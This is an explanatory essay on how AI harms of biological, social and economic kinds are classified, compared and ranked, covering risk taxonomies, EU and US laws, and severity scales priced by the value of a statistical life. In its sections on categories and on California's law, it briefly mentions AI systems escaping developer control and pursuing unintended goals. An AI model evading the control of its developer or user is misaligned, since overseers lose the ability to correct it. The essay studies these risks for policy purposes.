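# Biological, social and economic harms from advanced AI: how they are classified, compared and prioritised

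## The three kinds of harm and what it means to compare them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, that write text and computer code, analyse data and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Scientists, governments and the companies that build these systems have argued for years about the damage they could do. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* recounts that in 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the most extreme of many possible harms, and many of the others fall into three groups, which are biological, social and economic.

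Biological harm is illness and death from a pathogen that someone made, obtained or released with AI's help. Social harm is damage that AI causes or worsens to shared knowledge, relationships, rights or political institutions. Economic harm is the loss of work, income or bargaining power, and the widening of wealth gaps, when AI causes or worsens them.

### An epidemic, a captured government, an economy without work

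The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) summarises a representative example of the biological fear, taken from a 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. People create new pathogens in a laboratory, carry them to several chosen locations and infect large populations there. Humans carry out the whole attack, while AI contributes knowledge they lack and perhaps the design of the pathogen. In September 2026 Anthropic said its systems had blocked a related request, for help with a research proposal on mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, progressively more harmful. The company conceded that such research could also lead to better vaccines. Intent is often hard to judge in biology because the same work can serve either purpose.

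In the political case, a ruling party that expects to lose an election could use AI to fill the country's news feeds with invented stories and faked recordings of its opponents, at almost no cost, and win narrowly. It could then use AI to monitor the calls and messages of judges, journalists and its own officials, and dismiss anyone who looks likely to resist before they can organise. Grey and Segerie (2025) count both tactics among possible catastrophes in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook survey of the field. They describe disinformation that leaves a democracy unable to make collective decisions, and surveillance that gives a government control over hundreds of millions of people. Some elements of this scenario already exist. A fake video showed Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy surrendering, and prisons in the United States use AI to monitor inmates' calls.

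The economic scenario doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Companies find, one task at a time, that an AI system does office work more cheaply than an employee. Illustrators and translators lose commissions first. Later, accountants and programmers find that no employer will pay them more than the AI system costs. Output keeps growing, and most of the income from it goes to the people who own the computers and the models. Most people have little left to sell and little bargaining power, because employers who don't need their work have no reason to fear a strike.

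The epidemic and the economy without work differ in intent. The epidemic is misuse, which is harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about. The economy without work is a structural risk, which is harm that arises from incentives and institutions, without any one actor intending it or any one system failing. (Grey and Segerie use "systemic" for much the same thing.) The captured government has something of both, which is one reason why schemes for classifying AI harms differ on where to put it.

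### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The most detailed assessments of biological risk come from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on its September model Claude Mythos 5.1, places the model at level CB-1, meaning that it could give real help to a person with basic technical training who wanted to make a known weapon. A model at the next level, CB-2, could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and reached the same conclusion about its November successor, Mythos 5.2, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model available only to organisations it has approved, "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below the top, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo*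 (2026) reports. The abilities that matter most for social harm are more ordinary, such as fabricating footage and sifting other people's communications. Surveillance was among the malicious uses that Anthropic said in September it had blocked. The steepest recent change is in AI's ability to do paid work. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives AI systems 240 real freelance jobs that took people 29 hours on average, and professionals judge whether the results match the freelancers' work. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the jobs in October 2025 and 41.3% on 10 November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af*.

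None of these figures measures damage, and the difference between the two can be large. In a trial from the Mythos 5.2 safety report, quoted by thezvi, 13 of 16 participants in an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were. Novices have fared worse. The biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that chatbots frequently gave the participants incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. It is unclear how far that still holds for the models of late 2026.

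The employment figures also need careful interpretation. The Remote Labor Index leaves out manual work, conversations with the client and jobs that run for months, so 41% of its jobs is much less than 41% of remote work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on the regular work of their research organisation, Epoch AI, from graphic design to planning research projects. The two best models averaged 65%, and the researchers remark that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the number of benchmarks it has mastered. There is also some evidence of new demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, describes larger budgets for AI-related projects. Both companies have an interest in that finding, and larger budgets for some freelancers would not rule out losses for others.

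### Hazard, harm and risk

People who study risk distinguish between hazard and harm. A hazard is anything that could do damage, such as a dam above a town or a model that can coach someone through making a virus. Harm is the damage itself, such as people drowning or falling ill. Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened. Likelihood is the probability that an outcome of a stated severity happens within a stated period. "A 5% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic" is unclear unless the speaker says how many deaths would count as an epidemic and by what year it would happen.

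Risk combines severity and likelihood, most simply by multiplying them. A hypothetical town, for example, faces three dangers and has enough money to deal with only one.

| Danger | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it happens | Chance × deaths | Share of the risk the money would remove | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 50% | 10 | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| Warehouse fire | 10% | 100 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
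| Dam collapse | 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 10% | 2 |

The fourth column gives expected deaths, the average toll per town if many towns faced the same odds. A council that looked only at severity would consider only the dam, even if the chance of collapse were one in a billion. If it looked only at likelihood, it would worry most about the flood, the mildest of the three. Multiplying likelihood by severity corrects both mistakes, so it is the usual place to start.

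Expected deaths alone are a poor basis for ranking harms. An error in either the probability or the death toll can change the ranking. If the engineers have misjudged the dam and the true chance of failure is 0.1%, its expected toll drops from 20 to 2 and it moves from the top of the column to the bottom. The method also needs a common unit, and deaths work for floods and fires but not for a rigged election or a halved wage. Finally, multiplication treats 2,000 deaths in one night as exactly two hundred times as bad as ten, even if the 2,000 people are the whole town and nobody is left to rebuild it.

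Because of that last difficulty, writers on AI give extreme outcomes their own names. Catastrophic harm is harm above a stated high threshold, which varies between sources. Grey and Segerie set theirs at roughly 10% of the world's population affected, about 800 million people today, on condition that humanity can eventually recover. Counting people affected is a much looser test than counting deaths. The 1918 influenza, one of their historical examples, killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of everyone then alive. Mass unemployment could also qualify with hardly any deaths, and they do include it.

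Existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would meet the definition even if its subjects lived long lives. An existential catastrophe differs from a catastrophe in that humanity cannot recover from it. Survivors of a catastrophe can learn from what went wrong, but an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to learn, or no freedom to act on the lesson. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers conclude that preventing improbable but irreversible outcomes deserves priority alongside work on present harms. How much priority it deserves is disputed.

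### Worst, most probable, most reducible

In the invented town the dam is the worst danger and the flood is the most probable, but the council should spend its money on the warehouse. Someone who asks which AI harm is "the biggest" may likewise mean the worst, the most probable or the one most worth spending money on, and people often misunderstand one another in arguments because they are using different rankings.

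A debate about engineered viruses shows how easily a disagreement about likelihood can turn into an argument about severity. In Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, a blogger who considers AI-assisted bioweapons the most pressing issue facing humanity describes a debate with the futurist Ramez Naam, who thinks doomsday viruses are too difficult to create, even for AI. Much of the blogger's case is about how severe the harm would be, since such a virus could kill a large part of humanity and the human body can never be made fully secure. Naam could accept all of this and keep his position, because he doubts that such a virus is likely.

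The blogger also makes an argument about likelihood. He says experts in other fields have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would overtake them, and he points to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, for which a mathematician working with Claude announced a computer-checked proof in November 2026. The inference from mathematics to biology is shaky. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not carry far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and the blogger accepts that biology needs data from real experiments. He replies that small probabilities are enough to matter. If simulation raised the chance of a design working at the first attempt from 0.000001% to 0.1%, the expected toll of a single attempt with a weapon that would kill four billion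 people (a figure added for the arithmetic) would rise from 40 deaths to four million. The multiplication is correct, but both percentages are hypothetical, and Naam objects to exactly that kind of number.

Neither man changed his mind much until they began to discuss defences, such as controls on DNA-synthesis machines, early-warning systems for pathogens in air and water, and sterilisation of indoor air. Then they started to agree. The blogger's explanation is that people enjoy thinking about a problem only once somebody has ideas for solving it. A simpler explanation is that the subject had changed. Cleaner indoor air would also protect people against natural epidemics, so someone who thinks a doomsday virus very improbable can still think cleaner air is worth paying for. Whether effort does much good depends on tractability (how much of a problem a given proportional increase in resources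 would remove) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem already receives). Spending another million pounds on a severe and likely harm can still be a bad use of the money if nobody knows how to reduce the harm or many people are already working on it.

### Why anyone ranks them

Grey and Segerie write that grading harms by severity helps people direct limited resources. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The government cannot also spend its £100 million on retraining workers or protecting elections.

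Time for testing is short as well. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, was one of the newer model's outside testers, and thezvi infers from its report that it did not get to run many tests. Time spent testing for one danger is not available for the others. Skilled staff are even harder to reassign, since a virologist who can spot a workable protocol can contribute little to a study of wages.

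The attention of legislators and the public may be the scarcest of these resources, and people already disagree about where it should go. Some critics quoted by Prothom Alo say that talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way, such as job losses and discrimination against minorities. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, says in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood warrants. This is a strong objection to ranking harms by severity alone, but an incomplete one to ranking them by severity multiplied by probability, because a small chance of an enormous loss can still outweigh a large chance of a modest one.

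It is also reasonable to object to ranking harms at all, because the resources for addressing them do not all come from a single pool. If OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew their money from the British laboratory, nothing suggests that they would spend it on helping the unemployed. A ranking is most useful to those who can move their resources from one harm to another, such as a finance ministry, a foundation or a researcher choosing a career.

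## How AI harms are sorted into categories

Before anyone can rank harms, they have to decide what counts as one harm. An AI-assisted epidemic and an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could be two entries on a list, or a single entry called "weapons". Job losses could stand alone or share a heading with monopoly and data centres' electricity use. Researchers have published dozens of these lists. Some sort harms by cause, others by what they damage, and a few score each harm on several features. How harms are sorted can change which one ranks highest, and in Europe and the United States it also affects which dangers AI companies have to look for.

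### Sorting by cause

In the late 2010s, writers on AI risk mostly divided it into misuse and accidents. An accident here is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division left out structural risk. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis into the First World War.

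Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate structural causes from misuse and accidents by imagining that one person involved had behaved differently. If the danger would mostly have gone away, the cause is misuse or accident, and if it would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. An engineered epidemic remains misuse because it doesn't happen if the attackers change their minds. Unemployment remains structural because a company that keeps its accountants doesn't save the profession when competitors replace theirs and undercut it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves classify labour displacement as structural, along with monopoly in markets where AI gives large companies a growing advantage. In the case of the captured government, removing one ruthless leader would prevent one rigged election, but cheap surveillance would remain available to the next leader who expected to lose.

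Negligence is hard to place in this scheme. In an online debate, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant puts negligent disasters somewhere between accident and misuse, since nobody intends them but somebody is to blame. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that "accident" already allows for blame, and that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents while holding Boeing responsible. The structural category is a larger problem. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that structural causes also lie behind misuse and accidents, so a separate class of structural risks has vague boundaries. If a company skips its safety tests because a rival is about to release a model, and a terrorist then uses the untested model to make a virus, the harm fits all three categories.

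Later schemes keep this approach but change the categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, has chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and effects on the labour market under systemic risks. Social harms are split between the two, with "influence and manipulation" under malicious use and threats to human autonomy under systemic risks. The report has no heading for concentration of power, but Grey and Segerie include one among their systemic risks, alongside mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge. They also replace "accident" with "misalignment", meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and treat accidents as something that makes every other risk worse.

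Both schemes split social harm because its causes differ. A faked video of a candidate is one person's misuse of AI, while a public loss of trust in all video results from thousands of such acts and from the platforms that spread them. Sorting by cause helps identify who could have prevented a harm. It is much less helpful for comparing damage, since a faked video and an engineered virus both count as malicious use.

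### Sorting by subject

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is the largest attempt to reconcile the competing lists. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) report 1,725 risks taken from 74 existing frameworks. The team recorded each risk as its original authors had presented it, chose the existing classification that best fitted the collection, and then changed the categories until they covered every risk.

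*The AI Risk Repository* uses two classifications because some of its sources listed causes while others listed harms, and neither kind of list would fit inside the other. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. An earlier edition (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) covered 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks and coded 34% of them as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The remaining 31% can't be sorted into misuse and accident without guesswork, because the sources did not make the intention clear.

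The other classification is by subject, with seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the failures and limitations of AI systems. The repository has no categories for biological, social or economic harm, but most of each would fit into identifiable subdomains. The percentages come from the earlier edition.

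| Kind of harm | MIT subdomain | Share of all recorded risks | Share of frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% |
| Social | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 6% | 51% |
| Social | False or misleading information | 3% | 37% |
| Social | Polluted information and loss of a shared reality | 1% | 16% |
| Social | Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | 32% |
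| Social | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 33% |
| Social and economic | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 4% | 41% |
| Economic | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 3% | 41% |
| Economic | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 2% | 35% |

Pathogens share a subdomain with malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical and nuclear arms. Social harm is spread over four of the seven domains, or five if discrimination is included. A paper that warns of AI billionaires could go under either power centralisation or jobs, because both subdomains cover inequality. On the repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines "increased societal inequality" as a result of power centralisation, and the subdomain on jobs has inequality in its title.

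### How lumping and splitting change a ranking

If harms are ranked by how much researchers have written about them, the order depends on how the subdomains in the table are grouped. Among single subdomains, disinformation and surveillance account for 6% of the recorded risks, weapons and cyberattacks for 5%, power centralisation for 4%, and inequality and jobs for 3%. When the subdomains for each kind of harm are added together, leaving out power centralisation, social harm accounts for 17% and economic harm for 5%, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. Counting power centralisation as economic raises economic harm to 9%, nearly double the figure for weapons and cyberattacks, while counting it as social raises social harm to 21%. Under every grouping, the 5% for weapons and cyberattacks overstates biological harm because it includes cyberattacks and other kinds of weapons.

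The last column of the table gives yet another order, with weapons and cyberattacks first, mentioned in 57% of the frameworks. (These percentages can't be added together, because one framework may mention several subdomains.) Ranking by broader domain can be even more misleading. The socioeconomic and environmental domain appears in 76% of the frameworks, more than any other. This doesn't show that researchers worry most about work and wages, because the domain also includes failures of regulation and the carbon emissions of data centres, and only 41% of the frameworks mention inequality and jobs.

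How often a harm appears in the literature does not measure how dangerous it is. A paper that describes five types of disinformation adds five entries to the database, while one that mentions only "bioweapons" adds one. How finely harms are divided can also distort estimates of severity and likelihood, which does more damage. Suppose that over ten years there is a 50% chance of a cyberattack that kills ten people and a 0.1% chance of an engineered epidemic that kills a million. The expected tolls are 5 and 1,000 deaths. A panel that has to rate "cyberattacks and weapons" as one item may well take the likelihood from the cyberattack and the severity from the epidemic. Multiplying 50% by a million gives 500,000 expected deaths, about 500 times the correct total.

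Splitting a category of harm into several headings tends to make it rank lower. If 100 experts each name their greatest worry, and 40 of them choose some form of social harm but divide evenly over five headings, each heading gets eight votes. Another harm listed under a single heading would rank above all five with nine votes. It is safer to estimate specific outcomes separately, at about the same level of detail, and add them up only afterwards.

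### Sorting by dimension

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk by seven features instead of placing it in a single category. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons have their own entry. Job displacement has no separate entry but is the central event in what Chin calls gradual loss of control, where AI takes over paid work, people can no longer afford basic necessities, and they lose control over their lives.

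| Dimension | What it records | Biological attack | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause the harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI system succeeds at its task or fails | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI systems or both bring it about | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes it or many together | Single agent | Multi-agent |
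| Linearity | Whether causes follow in a chain or feed back on one another | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the effects stay with those involved or spill over | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect | First-order | First-order |

In the biological column, a person intends an attack and uses good advice from an AI system to design, produce and release a pathogen. People die as a direct result. In job displacement, the AI systems also work well, which is why employers buy them, but thousands of companies act at once and none intends to impoverish anyone. Job losses can also lead to more job losses, for example when people who are out of work spend less and the shops they used lay off staff.

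Some of the other entries are doubtful. Chin defines internalised reach as harm that falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity, which poorly describes an epidemic among strangers. The label "linear" also fits the attack only until release, because each case can then cause several more, which is a feedback process. Chin is not quite consistent on job displacement. The summary table lists gradual loss of control as competent and first-order, but the discussion treats both features as variable. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and these examples suggest that classifying harms along them is too.

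The method is still useful for finding similarities that sorting by subject hides. Chin groups AI surveillance by an authoritarian regime with biological weapons because both involve someone deliberately using a capable system to do harm. Damage to people's ability to reason for themselves is grouped with the dangers of an international AI race, as unintentional and second-order. For someone planning countermeasures, this suggests that checks on who uses a system may help against a secret police force but will do little for a public that has stopped thinking critically. Chin does not rank the risks or estimate their probability or severity.

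### A poisoner's chatbot and a firm that buys a government

The same harm can fit more than one category in the MIT scheme. If a chatbot helps a malicious person grow a dangerous virus, the harm fits under weapons, because the person used AI to make one. It fits equally well under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", a subdomain of system failures and limitations. This subdomain covers models whose abilities increase the potential for mass harm, including through weapons development, whether malicious people or the AI system itself cause the harm. The MIT team records risks as their sources present them, so two papers about the same virus could end up in different domains.

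Chin's causal pathways remove most of the conflict between the labels "misuse" and "dangerous capability". The model's ability to help with a weapon is the hazard, the release of the pathogen is the event, and the deaths are the consequence. Dangerous capability and misuse are then two steps in the same pathway, so a comparison of harms should count the deaths only once. The choice of label can still affect who has to act. People who call the case misuse tend to think of identity checks and monitoring users, while people who call it a dangerous capability tend to think of what the developer should have tested or removed before release.

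The firm is harder to classify. It might automate most of a country's office work and spend the profits on newspapers, campaign donations and well-paid posts for retired regulators, until no government dares to tax it or break it up. Its fortune is an economic harm if it widens wealth gaps. The loss of any check on the firm is a social harm because it damages political institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme gives no single answer either, since the firm grows through market forces that nobody designed but buys its influence on purpose, perhaps without using AI for that part.

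It makes sense to treat the case as an economic harm that leads to a social one, or in Chin's terms a first-order effect followed by a second-order one. Lost wages and the wealth gap count once under economic harm, and the loss of democratic control counts once under social harm. Otherwise a ranking could count that loss under both, or omit it because economists and political scientists each thought it was the other's subject. Recording the link between the two harms also shows where someone could intervene. Competition law or a tax on the firm's profits might prevent the political harm years before anyone tried to gain influence by buying a newspaper.

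### What counts in law and company policy

Researchers can use overlapping categories, but a law has to specify what a company must assess. The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. The main threshold in the EU rules is the amount of computation used to train a model. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations.

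The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must always assess four risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. They must also list other possible systemic risks. The Code's examples include concentration of power and threats to democratic processes and economic security. Each company decides which risks on its list are systemic, and for those it may use looser criteria than capability levels. Companies must therefore always assess biological harm and one form of social harm, manipulation, but economic harm only if they conclude that their model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

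The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomes the mention of democratic processes but calls the wording too abstract to act on. It proposes naming concrete threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. The signatories have also found the category difficult. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which their taskforce discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios. Even a precise definition would leave out much of the danger of a captured government, such as secretly reading judges' messages, which does not involve manipulating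 anyone.

California took a more numerical approach with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which came into force on 1 January 2026. The law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The damage must be to property and come from a single incident, according to *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists the dangerous capabilities that narrow the law further: helping to create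 a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack, doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, and evading the control of the developer or user.

The figure of fifty has no special scientific standing. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, and Grey and Segerie set their threshold at about 800 million people affected. Two people who agree that AI poses a "catastrophic" risk could be thinking of disasters that differ in size by a factor of millions.

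California's threshold is low, but it still excludes many serious harms. The anthrax letters of 2001, which Chin describes as one of the worst biological attacks in history, killed five people and infected 17 others, so they would fall short of the casualty figure. A wave of faked recordings that swung an election would also be excluded, because it would injure nobody and damage no property. Mass redundancies would not count either. If 100,000 people each lost $20,000 a year in wages, the annual loss would be $2 billion, twice the law's figure, but it would be lost income, not property damage, and would result from thousands of separate decisions by employers.

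New York has moved towards California's position. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the final text, signed in March 2026, adopts some of California's key definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI notes that the Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, and California uses the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Wiley also lists several exclusions, including risk from lawful activity of the federal government. This exclusion matters for social harm because a government trying to keep power may first make its surveillance lawful.

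The companies' own frameworks concentrate on a similar set of dangers. Chin reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour among the areas of consensus. Persuasion is not on that list, and the leading companies have handled it differently. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework until April 2025, then left it to its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had no threshold for persuasion because the company thought too little was known about the capability. All three companies revise these documents often.

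OpenAI's April 2025 framework set a much higher bar than California's. It defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A deep recession could easily do that much economic damage, but the framework did not track unemployment as a category.

### Whether diffuse economic harm belongs on these lists

One good reason for leaving job losses off the list is the European requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to between five and fifteen companies. Job losses don't fit that design well, because an employer can replace a translator with an old, cheap model that is good enough. A definition broad enough to include such models could impose heavy duties on companies whose products pose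 little other danger.

It would also be unclear what the developer should do. A company can train a model to refuse to help with a virus, but it can't easily tell which of its millions of subscriptions will lead to somebody losing a job, and there is no single incident to report. Chin points out that the hazard here is general competence, which is largely what people want from AI. Removing it would remove the benefits too, so most of the response has to come later, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their income.

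Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument is a reason to avoid too narrow a list. They write that people who focus on misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm, where there is a culprit or a faulty machine, and so overlook earlier opportunities to prevent it. Requiring a "single incident" puts this narrow focus into law and excludes by definition any damage that builds up slowly. Chin accepts that job displacement is difficult to control at the source, but also considers it insufficient to focus on developers, since many of the risks are outside their control.

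The case for omitting mass unemployment is convincing for safety tests run before a model's release. Governments have better tools for dealing with it, including taxes, benefits and competition law, and testing a model in a laboratory would reveal little about next year's wages. But these reasons concern who can be held responsible and what a developer can measure, not how severe or likely mass unemployment would be. The omission also limits the evidence available, because companies must keep producing assessments of weapons and cyberattacks, but California's law does not require them to publish what they know about the jobs their models replace.

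## Putting deaths, money and lost freedom on one scale

Mass unemployment could be a catastrophe even if no legal list of catastrophic risks includes it. Judging whether it would be worse than an epidemic requires a scale that covers both lost wages and lost lives. Harms of one kind are easy to rank, since 200 deaths are plainly worse than 20. A common scale must also match harms of different kinds, so that an epidemic and a rigged election on the same level are about equally bad. Otherwise, the ranking depends on who drew up the levels. The scale must also reach high enough to distinguish among the worst outcomes.

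### A scale with five levels

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a scale of this kind in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts about the 24 risks in the MIT repository's classification. The survey was a Delphi study, which runs in several rounds so that anonymous experts can see one another's answers and reasons and revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years.

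The team described every level for ten kinds of harm, adapting the descriptions from a severity scale by the researcher Simon Mylius and a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023) had left severity to a later version. The three kinds of harm below matter most for comparing epidemics, dictatorships and lost incomes.

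| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
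| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

"Lock-in" means a regime so entrenched that nobody can remove it. The other seven kinds of harm are damage to infrastructure, property and the environment; malicious content; differential treatment; and losses of civil rights and privacy. Experts who expected several kinds of harm at once had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the results, so the scale doesn't add harms together. For example, an epidemic that killed 900,000 people and gave a government a pretext for abolishing elections would rate no higher than one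 that killed as many people but had no effect on elections.

### The price of a death at each level

Checking whether the entries in a row match requires an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. Governments already use one, called the value of a statistical life. It is the total amount that a large group of people would pay for small cuts in their individual risks that together prevent one death. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and they would pay $10 million in total, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

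The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates every year, currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central estimate as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

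Valued at $14.2 million each, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophic financial loss. At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths. Kearsley's low and high estimates change the multiple to 66 and 215, so the death and financial thresholds are far apart under every official figure.

The lower limits of each level also imply a dollar value per death. Level 3 starts at one death or $1 million, and level 4 at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply $1 million a death. Level 5, which covers the worst harms, starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 a death. By the US government's reckoning, these values are about 14 times too low at levels 3 and 4 and 142 times too low at level 5.

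The first version of the rubric matched money to deaths even less closely, with a financial threshold for catastrophe of $10 billion, or $10,000 a death. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold after testers pointed out that some risks already caused that much damage in a year. They left the ceiling of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between two levels. To match a million deaths, the threshold would have to be about $14 trillion, which is more than $10 trillion, the last figure in the rubric's range.

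These thresholds make economic harm look worse relative to biological harm than it should. An epidemic must kill more than a million people to count as catastrophic by its death toll, while a fall in wages counts if the loss is worth 7,000 lives. In one of the study's two scenarios, the experts gave weapons and unemployment almost the same chance of catastrophe. A reader who concluded that the two were equally dangerous could be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

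The bias is hard to correct because an epidemic can also reach the same level through its economic costs. One that killed 10,000 people but closed airports and factories could easily cost the world $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different ways of reaching that level, and the ratings don't show whether a given expert had in mind 10,000 deaths or 10 million.

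By contrast, the scale probably understates political harm. The team itself suggests that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also puts an "existential threat to humanity" on the same level as a million deaths, although the death of everyone alive would be more than 8,000 times as many.

### Objections to pricing lives

The value of a statistical life summarises how people trade small risks of death against money, which they do whenever they take a dangerous job for higher pay or buy a cheaper, less safe car. The EPA explains that it doesn't measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, so the most common objection, that a life has no price, misreads the figure.

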